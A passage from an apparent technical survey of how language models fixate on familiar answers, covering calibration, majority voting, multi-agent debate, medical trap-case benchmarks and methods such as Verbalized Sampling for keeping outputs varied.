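| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.50 | 0.66 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3 |

The long problems didn't reduce accuracy or add steps. The paper still infers a mental set, because the models took three steps with a chain of thought and one without it. But they took three steps even when no long problems came first, so the habit can't have come from those problems.

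The accuracy figures are also doubtful, because two of the six printed answers to the shortcut problems are wrong. For example, the paper gives 15 as the solution to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, but the correct answer is 16. If the researchers graded with these answers, a perfect solver would score four out of six, or 0.67. All three models reached that score after the long problems, so they may have solved every shortcut problem. The experiment is therefore no evidence that repeating a method makes a model stick to it, and the problems were probably too easy to rule that effect out.

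### When the default is right

A default can be an accurate base rate, meaning the true share of cases with each answer. Contextual calibration implicitly assumes that all answers are equally common. A more general correction replaces the default with the true share:

corrected score = P(answer | input) × true share of the answer ÷ default

In the worked example, the default for "positive" was 0.7. If 70% of the reviews really are positive, the last two terms cancel and the probability stays at 0.6. Flipping the answer to negative would then lower the chance of being right from 60% to 40%.

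In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) treat a model's average prediction as its default and compare it with the true share of each answer. The gap depended on the task. On a set of customer requests, matching the two would have meant moving no more than 3.3% of the probability, so there was little to correct. On financial news, it would have meant moving 17% to 38%, depending on the model. Correcting for the default made one commercial model's confidence somewhat more accurate on financial news, but labelled examples helped far more.

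Correcting for common wording can also lower accuracy, because a common phrase is sometimes the right answer. On an easy set of school science questions, Holtzman and colleagues' score lowered the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. They suggest that many of the right answers were stock phrases, so discounting familiar wording removed a useful clue. On a set of yes-or-no questions that were too hard for the smallest GPT-3 model they tested, always giving the default answer was 62.2% accurate, while using the corrected score was 53.5% accurate.

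Correcting for a model's default answer is riskiest when that answer is right and the prompt is wrong. NQ-Swap rewards a model for repeating a false name from a passage, but most users would want the true one. Pham Van and Tran tested two methods, CAD and AdaCAD, that subtract the answer a model would give without the supplied facts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B false facts along with 267 questions it could answer correctly by itself. The model answered 19.9% of the questions wrong with ordinary prompting, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. When the supplied facts were true, AdaCAD did better than ordinary prompting.

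AdaCAD subtracts more of the model's default prediction when it differs more from the prediction made with the supplied facts. But the size of the difference doesn't show which prediction is right. With false facts in the prompt, the average weight of the subtraction was 0.375 when the model's default answer was correct and 0.367 when it wasn't.

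## Scaffolds that make the model test a rival answer

Calibration discounts a model's default answer without checking whether it is wrong. A scaffold can use extra model calls to weigh the default against an alternative. Majority voting, the best-known scaffold, only counts answers, so it corrects random errors but can make a bias the answers share worse.

### What a majority vote can correct

In self-consistency, a model writes several chains of thought for the same question, and a program returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the method and found that 5 or 10 chains usually provide most of the gain. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an improvement of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K and attributes it to different chains going wrong in different places.

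Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each sample has the same chance, p, of being right, independently of the others. A majority of 11 samples is right when at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = sum over k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 11. The same formula with larger numbers gives the last column:

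| Accuracy of one sample | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

Voting amplifies the model's most common answer. If a model answers £64 to the coat question 70% of the time and the correct £100 otherwise, taking the majority of 11 answers lowers its chance of being right from 30% to 8%. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes, but only if no wrong answer gets more.

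Each sample involves fresh random choices, but all samples come from the same weights and prompt, so they share whatever makes a particular wrong answer attractive. They therefore aren't independent in the way the table assumes. Average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a model's samples are right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, for an average of 60%. A vote of 11 samples would be right almost always on the first half and 8% of the time on the second, so overall accuracy would fall to 54% instead of rising to 75%.

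Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers comes from such preferences. They used some runs to estimate which wrong answers a model favours on each question, simulated independent draws from those preferences, and compared the result with another run. In five open models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on hard science questions and 59 to 78% on competition mathematics, though GPT-4.1's samples came from a different procedure. The study doesn't show whether the preferences come from the training data.

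Voting among a model's sampled answers can lower the chance of a right answer on most questions even while it raises average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama 3 8B, it raised average accuracy from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered that chance on 65.7% of the questions. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness, since the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time even on the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most.

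Both of those models are small and don't have reasoning training. Reasoning before answering makes a model's errors rarer but more alike, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The study ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

match rate = sum over answers of nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

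Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give one particular answer, a. If six samples are wrong, and four give £64 while the other two give different answers from each other, the rate is (4 × 3) ÷ (6 × 5) = 0.4. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on competition-style mathematics. But the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so voting was about as useful with reasoning as without it.

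To do better than a vote, a scaffold must sometimes overrule it. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a rescue is an override that replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression is the reverse:

change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) ÷ questions

A scaffold that overrules the vote on 20 of 100 questions, with 12 rescues and 8 regressions, gains only four points.

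### Clinical cases that resemble a familiar diagnosis

Medical questions are a good test of whether models consider a rival answer, because different diseases can share most of their symptoms. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a blood thinner, which often suggests bleeding in the brain, but was born without a brain. About half of the questions let the model choose to gather more information first.

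Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got 52% and o1 got 48%. The models were also overconfident. Their answers over 15 runs agreed more than their accuracy justified, so a vote among those answers would have been overconfident too.

The models date from 2024 or very early 2025, and most of the physicians got 20 of the questions wrong. The questions also have no control versions, so a wrong answer might come from missing knowledge or a confusing question rather than the Einstellung effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge they haven't formally validated their questions as a measure of that effect.

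*MedEinst*, published in January 2026, supplies the missing controls with 5,383 matched pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The control case describes a patient with one disease. The trap case changes the decisive evidence so that a different diagnosis becomes correct, and leaves the rest of the description alone. The main measure is:

bias trap rate = pairs with the control right and the same diagnosis repeated for the trap ÷ pairs with the control right

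Leaving out the pairs with a wrong control removes many cases in which the model simply didn't know the disease. The paper tested 17 systems: ten general models, five medical models and two multi-agent scaffolds. These are some of the results for single models:

| Model | Control right | Both right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
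| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 11.3% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45.0% | 7.2% | 66.1% |
| Lingshu 7B (medical) | 14.9% | 3.2% | 36.7% |

Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 controls right. In the trap cases paired with those 54, it repeated the old diagnosis 28 times, found the new one 16 times and gave some other answer 10 times. In over 35% of its errors, its reasoning left out the decisive evidence.

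The paper argues that stronger models are easier to trap because they have stronger priors. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't, and the smallest of the three Qwen3 models had the highest trap rate among them. A low trap rate isn't always good, since Lingshu 7B had one but found both diagnoses in only 3.2% of pairs.

The trap rate mainly measures fixation on a familiar presentation and is not a direct measure of a preference for common diseases, because the researchers kept only cases in which the source dataset gave the right diagnosis and its closest rival almost the same probability, less than 0.5% apart. This selection also makes the controls hard, since even a careful doctor might choose the diagnosis that the dataset marks as wrong.

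Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also judged the pairs. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them agreed that the trap case made its new diagnosis plausible and likely. Yet when they had to diagnose the cases themselves, these models fell into the trap 46 to 61% of the time. They may be much better at recognizing what the evidence supports when someone names the rival diagnosis for them. Or they may have found both diagnoses plausible, in which case some traps have two defensible answers. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%.

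### One case, step by step

The same paper introduces ECR-Agent, a scaffold that makes a model compare its first diagnosis with rivals. The published example is a 22-year-old man with sudden stabbing chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. His family has a history of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had a pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in a leg, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The baseline model diagnosed a pneumothorax in both cases.

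ECR-Agent handles the trap case in four steps:

1. The model lists up to five likely diagnoses, with pneumothorax first. Separately, it summarises the case without proposing a diagnosis and marks each finding as present, absent or not mentioned. The old clot therefore stays on record even if the first guess ignored it.
2. The scaffold searches PubMed, an index of medical papers, and OpenTargets, a database of drug targets and diseases, for findings that distinguish the candidates. It links these to the patient's findings in a graph. Here the old clot supports an embolism and counts against a pneumothorax.
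3. The model works out what each diagnosis predicts and rereads the case for anything missing. The text mentions no scan that shows a pneumothorax, so that diagnosis gets a penalty.
4. In a final audit, the model considers its first guess, the graph and similar cases from a stored collection. It changes the diagnosis to pulmonary embolism.

The graph also gives each diagnosis a score, in which a, b and c are adjustable weights:

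score = a × matching findings − b × conflicting findings − c × missing findings

The final answer is right, but some of the evidence for it is doubtful. The graph treats a personal history of pneumothorax as a match, although the trap case had removed that history. It counts the missing scan against pneumothorax but not against embolism, even though doctors normally confirm both with a scan. An old clot makes an embolism more likely but doesn't rule out pneumothorax.

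### Where the gains come from

The researchers built ECR-Agent on Qwen3 32B and tested it with and without its stored experience. The last column follows from the other three and, like the trap rate, covers only pairs with the control right:

| Version | Control right | Both right | Bias trap rate | Other wrong answer to the trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B alone | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% | 27.1% |
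| With the reasoning steps | 55.5% | 19.9% | 38.3% | 25.7% |
| With stored experience as well | 69.5% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 31.4% |

The full version got both cases right more often than any other system in the study, though still in less than a quarter of pairs. Most of the improvement came from better ordinary diagnosis. Among pairs where the model got the control right, the reasoning steps raised the share of traps solved from 29% to 36%. With stored experience added, the share was 35%, so the trap rate fell further only because the model replaced the old diagnosis with other wrong answers. These shares are only roughly comparable, because each version solved a different set of controls.

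ECR-Agent doesn't change the model's weights, but it relies on much more than prompts. Its stored experience comes from 853 cases in the benchmark's training set, with at most 20 per disease. Whenever the model misdiagnosed one of these cases, GPT-5 gave it feedback for up to three rounds, and the scaffold saved the reasoning that ended in the correct diagnosis. The competing systems received no such cases. The reasoning steps include the literature searches, so the experiment doesn't show what the prompts would achieve alone.

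The paper does not report how many tokens the method uses, how long it takes or how much it costs. Each case needs searches and separate calls for the guesses, the summary, the graph, the rereading and the audit. A fairer baseline would give plain Qwen3 32B the same stored cases and search results.

### Stepping back to a principle

Step-back prompting takes far less computation, since it only adds a preliminary question about the general principle behind a problem. In an example from *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024), the model answers a question about a chemical reaction by first recalling the principles that govern such reactions and then applying them. *Take a Step Back* (2023) introduced the method and reported significant improvements on factual, common-sense and specialist questions.

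That evidence comes from models that are now obsolete, and better overall accuracy doesn't show that a bias became weaker. Step-back prompting also doesn't produce a rival answer. It should help with the coat problem, because the general relation between full price, discount and sale price leads to the right equation. It could backfire with an altered riddle, because the principle that riddles depend on double meanings leads back to the horse. Like CausalCoT, step-back prompting works only if the model correctly identifies the type of problem, and a misleading resemblance can interfere with that.

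### Debate between copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over a few rounds. This provides a rival answer whenever the first answers differ. But the debaters are often copies of one model, so a strong bias may lead them all to the same answer before the debate starts.

Debate sometimes beats a single answer, but it usually does no better than a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of multi-agent systems. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on the agents' first answers 74.7%. This was the most favourable result for multi-agent systems among the five studies with a single-answer baseline. Across those five studies' 358 comparisons, multi-agent systems scored 3.2 points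 below the single answer on average. In 474 comparisons with voting or with a baseline of similar cost, multi-agent systems did no better in 74%. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so these figures may not hold for the wider literature.

Choi and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) summarises. Under their assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer may rise or fall in any round of debate, but its expected value stays the same. *Learning from Self-Debate* argues that training models to debate can alter this, but such training requires changing the weights.

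Debaters also think for longer than a model that answers once, which could itself improve their answers. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, controlled for this by having three copies of a model either debate or reconsider their answers alone for the same number of rounds. The table shows differences in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy, debate compared with a vote on first answers | Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reconsidering alone |
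|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +7.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

They also calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

effective voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the agents tend to be right or wrong on the same questions. The three agents count as three effective voters at ρ = 0, one and a half at ρ = 0.5, and one at ρ = 1. On questions where they initially disagreed, the agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone.

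The agents often seem to adopt a rival answer without testing it. When an agent based on Qwen3.5 changed its answer in a debate, it gave the new answer 65.4% of the time even if researchers stopped it before it had written any reasoning of its own. For agents working alone, the figure was 22.3%. When two agents outnumbered a third and all three later agreed, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases.

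*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports similar problems with ten copies of a small model. The copies often abandoned correct answers after reading the others' responses, and having each copy correct its own work alone was more efficient.

The results in *MedEinst* are less clear. The paper says that its two multi-agent scaffolds, which also used Qwen3 32B, amplify bias. But MDAgent, in which agents with different roles debate, had a trap rate of 40.3%, slightly below the 43.5% of the model alone. Its main weakness was ordinary diagnosis, where it got only 29.7% of controls right. When it got a control right, it solved the trap 35% of the time, as often as ECR-Agent, though on a smaller and perhaps easier set of cases.

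Debate helps more when each agent holds different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a choice between four candidates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Debate got 18.2% right, and a vote using similar compute got 1.0%. But guessing would have scored 25%, and one copy with all the evidence got 92.5%, so putting everything in one prompt worked much better.

### Whether different models share errors

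Giving each copy of the model a different role can apparently make their errors less alike, but not reliably. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested an advocate, a sceptic and a domain expert on six datasets. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the sceptic's varied more, from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another.

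Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence of what the group knew, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

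Mixing models can reduce shared errors without improving accuracy much. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between errors fell by 0.175, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that including a weaker model in a debate can also lower its accuracy.

Overlapping training data could explain why models share errors, since developers draw on much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with shared characteristics agreed more often on wrong answers, which fits that explanation, but so did more accurate models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Models trained on different text can also make the same error when one wrong option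 is especially plausible.

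## Keeping answers varied while reducing bias

Voting, debate and calibration are all meant to produce one correct answer. Someone who wants ten names for a villain or several approaches to a proof needs different answers, so a method that reduces bias may make a model less useful to them.

### How a correction can narrow the output

A rigid format makes answers easy to check but leaves out anything that doesn't fit it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites evidence that fixed templates systematically reduce variety. Prescribing one method can also reduce variety. A prompt that requires an equation for the coat problem prevents the model from trying likely prices until one works. If the prescribed method doesn't suit a problem, the model has no alternative. A majority vote discards uncommon answers, even when they are correct.

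According to *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, narrower output helps in programming, where models produce efficient code more often, but does harm when people need to hear a range of opinions.

### Wording, method and final answer

Answers can differ in wording but not in substance. When researchers asked a model five times for a joke about drinking, it told five versions of the same joke about why scientists don't trust atoms. Two solutions to the coat problem can reach the same answer, £100, by different methods, so each kind of variety needs its own measure.

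For wording, researchers often use ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. Less overlap means more variety. To compare meaning, they turn each response into a list of numbers and calculate:

variety of meaning = 1 − average cosine similarity between responses

Measures of variety in meaning and in wording can give different results. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the prompt for GPT-4.1's poems in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), variety of meaning rose from 10.6% to 15.2%, but overlap in wording stayed about the same (21.0 and 21.6).

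Variety of method is harder to measure because someone has to identify the methods. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, measure differences in the flow of computation separately from differences in wording. A simple alternative is the chance that two attempts at a problem use different methods:

variety of method = 1 − sum of p² over all methods

Here p is the share of attempts that use a given method. If half of the attempts use an equation and half use trial and error, the result is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. This has to be calculated separately for each problem, because a model that always uses equations on half of its problems and trial and error on the rest looks balanced overall but never varies its approach to any one problem.

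For final answers, the simplest measure is the number of different valid ones. A model in the *SimpleStrat* slides fails this test badly, opening a game of rock paper scissors with "rock" 99 times out of 100. Counting alone would reward a long list of poor answers, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also take quality into account:

score = total quality of the distinct answers ÷ highest possible total for that many answers

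Even this score can favour quantity over quality. On a set of real user requests, the best single model averaged 42.6 distinct answers out of 50, with an average quality of 3.0, and scored 23.8%. Picking a model at random for each request gave 27.8 distinct answers, with a higher average quality of 3.7, but scored only 18.1%.

### Which debiasing studies measured variety

The tests of warnings, blinding, symbolic rewriting, calibration and ECR-Agent mainly measured accuracy, the size of a bias or distance from a reference answer. None of these can show whether a method also made the output more uniform.

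*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) comes closer. One of its prompts tells the model how skewed its earlier answers were, for example that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, and asks for a particular distribution instead. Another mentions mode collapse, the tendency to return the same few responses, and tells the model to counteract it. The study examines the spread of answers, but the skew is in random choices rather than in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured both variety and factual accuracy, but not whether the model became less likely to give a familiar wrong answer. The argument that debiasing narrows output is therefore based mostly on how the methods work, not on direct measurement.

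### Coverage and the choice of method

Coverage is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers estimate it by drawing n samples, of which c are correct:

coverage = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, the coverage of three attempts is 1 − 56 ÷ 120 = 53%.

Coverage can fall while ordinary accuracy rises. Suppose that each problem can be solved by only one of two methods. One model picks a method at random on every attempt. Another always uses the same method on a given problem, and its choice is right for 60% of problems:

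| | 1 attempt | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Method picked at random | 50% | 94% |
| Same method every time | 60% | 60% |

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* examines how training can produce the second kind of model. The researchers fine-tuned small models on school mathematics problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python code. When each problem had solutions in only one format, accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but coverage over many attempts eventually fell sharply. The models had come to solve some problems almost always in code and others almost always in ordinary language. When each problem had solutions in both formats, coverage stayed fairly stable, even though the overall mix was still half and half.

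The researchers' explanation is that the data never showed why a problem had one kind of solution and not the other, so the models relied on irrelevant cues. Their best evidence comes from an artificial task in which a chain of equations splits into two branches and only one leads to the answer. Reordering the equations, which doesn't affect the logic, could make a model choose the other branch. When the training solutions also explained the choice of branch, coverage didn't shrink.

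In models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the first word of the reasoning, such as "Okay", largely determined whether the model checked its work or went straight to a solution. Depending on this word, accuracy varied by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8. These results don't show which features of a question lead a model to choose a particular first word.

The unused methods were still available. Starting attempts from eight likely first tokens recovered much of the lost coverage. The paper argues that this works better than raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, but its figures show little difference late in training, when the loss of coverage occurs. After one pass through the training data, a small Qwen model solved 73% of problems within eight attempts with varied first tokens and 62% with a moderately higher temperature. After eight passes,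 the figures were 73% and 72%.

### Typicality bias

Post-training can also narrow output through the people who rate a model's responses. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They model the rating like this:

reward = true quality + α × log P(response)

P(response) is the probability that the pretrained model gives the response, and α is the strength of the bias. Developers train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the pretrained version, and a number β sets how strongly they hold it back. The ideal result of that training is:

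new probability ∝ P(response)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If several responses are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which gives the most common response a larger share. With an illustrative γ of 5, four equally good jokes would change as follows:

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
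| After | 78.8% | 18.7% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

To test for this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model used to measure typicality. But equally correct responses can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical, so some of this preference could be justified.

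Mode collapse also has causes other than typicality bias. In the researchers' own test with the model Tulu 3, the variety of its poems fell from 45.4% in the pretrained version to 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and then to 10.8% after training on preferences. More than two thirds of the loss therefore came before preference training, the stage that the theory describes. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples can instead make output too varied, depending on the model and the data.

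### Asking for answers with probabilities

In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks a model for several responses at once, each with a probability. Typically, the user requests five responses sampled at random from the full distribution, or only ones with probabilities below 0.10.

In Zhang and colleagues' explanation, a collapsed model still gives its most typical response, but the prompt changes what that response is. The most typical response to a request for a joke is one famous joke. A request for five jokes calls for a list, which can include less famous ones. Asking for probabilities as well can lead the model to describe how common each answer is.

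They tested this by asking for the names of US states. GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were much closer than an equal weighting to how often each state appears in a large web corpus. The mismatch with the corpus was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.44 for equal weighting, where 0 means identical distributions. This is only one simple question, and a model can describe a distribution without using it to choose its answers.

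The next table compares the basic version of the method with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list. People rated the variety of pairs of texts from 1 to 4, and the other rows are averages across models:

| Measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated variety, poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Rated variety, stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
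| Rated variety, jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of the valid answers found, open-ended questions | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Responses that were valid, open-ended questions | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Top answer correct, factual questions | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |
| Any of five answers correct, factual questions | 43.0% | 43.8% | 44.8% |

For jokes and open-ended questions, most of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories. When asked for one story at a time with the opening "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote about a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at work.

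The method also produced more varied mathematics problems for training other models. Three small models fine-tuned on 1,000 of these problems averaged 36.1% on mathematics tests, compared with 34.3% when the problems came from plain lists and 30.6% when they were requested one at a time.

The paper says that quality remained comparable, but this is truer of some models than others. GPT-4.1's score from an AI judge fell from 68.6 to 63.7 for poems and from 59.7 to 54.5 for stories. A version that asked for further batches over several turns mostly avoided this loss, scoring 69.6 for poems and 58.9 for stories. More capable models generally gained more variety.

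### Later tests of Verbalized Sampling

Liu and colleagues found that asking for all the answers in a single prompt gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time. This supports requesting a list, but doesn't show whether adding probabilities to it helps.

*Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that with Verbalized Sampling, its stories shrank to single sentences unless the prompt included an instruction about length. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* argues more broadly that methods designed to vary a small set of answers start repeating themselves before someone on a long search has seen enough.

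The prompt probably doesn't recover all the variety a model has lost. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling and restoring some of a model's pretrained layers complement each other. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write a short text that goes into the prompt. On four commercial models, adding this text produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct responses and slightly improved quality. The method leaves the commercial models' weights unchanged but requires training the extra model first.

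### Generating freely, then checking strictly

A scaffold can keep variety and strictness apart by letting the model propose several approaches in any form, then applying the same check to each. For the coat that costs £80 after a 20% discount, the check is to take 20% off each proposed price:

| Approach | Proposed price | After 20% off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 20% of £80 | £64 | £51.20 | Reject |
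| Add 20% of £80 | £96 | £76.80 | Reject |
| Solve 0.8 × price = 80 | £100 | £80 | Accept |
| Try likely prices | £100 | £80 | Accept |

The check would accept £100 even if nine out of ten approaches gave £64, whereas a vote would choose £64. The check also leaves two methods that a user can compare.

The alternative is to prescribe the equation from the start. Suppose that an attempt takes 300 tokens and a check takes 100. Five free attempts with checks use 2,000 tokens, and one prescribed attempt with a check uses 400. If each free attempt has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others, their coverage (the chance that at least one is right) is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. If the prescribed method works 90% of the time on problems that suit it and never on others, it has the higher chance of producing a right answer only if it suits more than about 92% of problems.

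These invented figures overstate the benefit of free generation, because attempts from one model tend to share errors. Asking for different methods may help, but the model might give the same method five times in different words. More attempts also give an imperfect check more chances to fail. If the check accepts 5% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one of the five attempts is both wrong and accepted is 16%. With one prescribed attempt on a suitable problem, the chance is 0.5%. Prescribing a method makes sense when the type of problem is known and the check is weak, while free generation works better for unfamiliar problems with a reliable check.

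*Lost in the Request* (2026) uses free generation with checks to rewrite requests for testing email assistants. Asking for one rewrite at a time had kept producing the same stock opening, so the researchers ask for six in one call, each with a different framing, and remove any that fail fixed rules. They then send judges the remaining rewrite whose opening words they have used least so far. If none passes, they repeat the call two or three times.

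For creative work, strict checks should cover only what the user requires, such as a story's length or the characters it must include. Filtering by an overall quality score is riskier. If a model trained on human ratings assigns the score, it may have learned the raters' typicality bias, and would then tend to choose the more typical story, such as the one about Elara.
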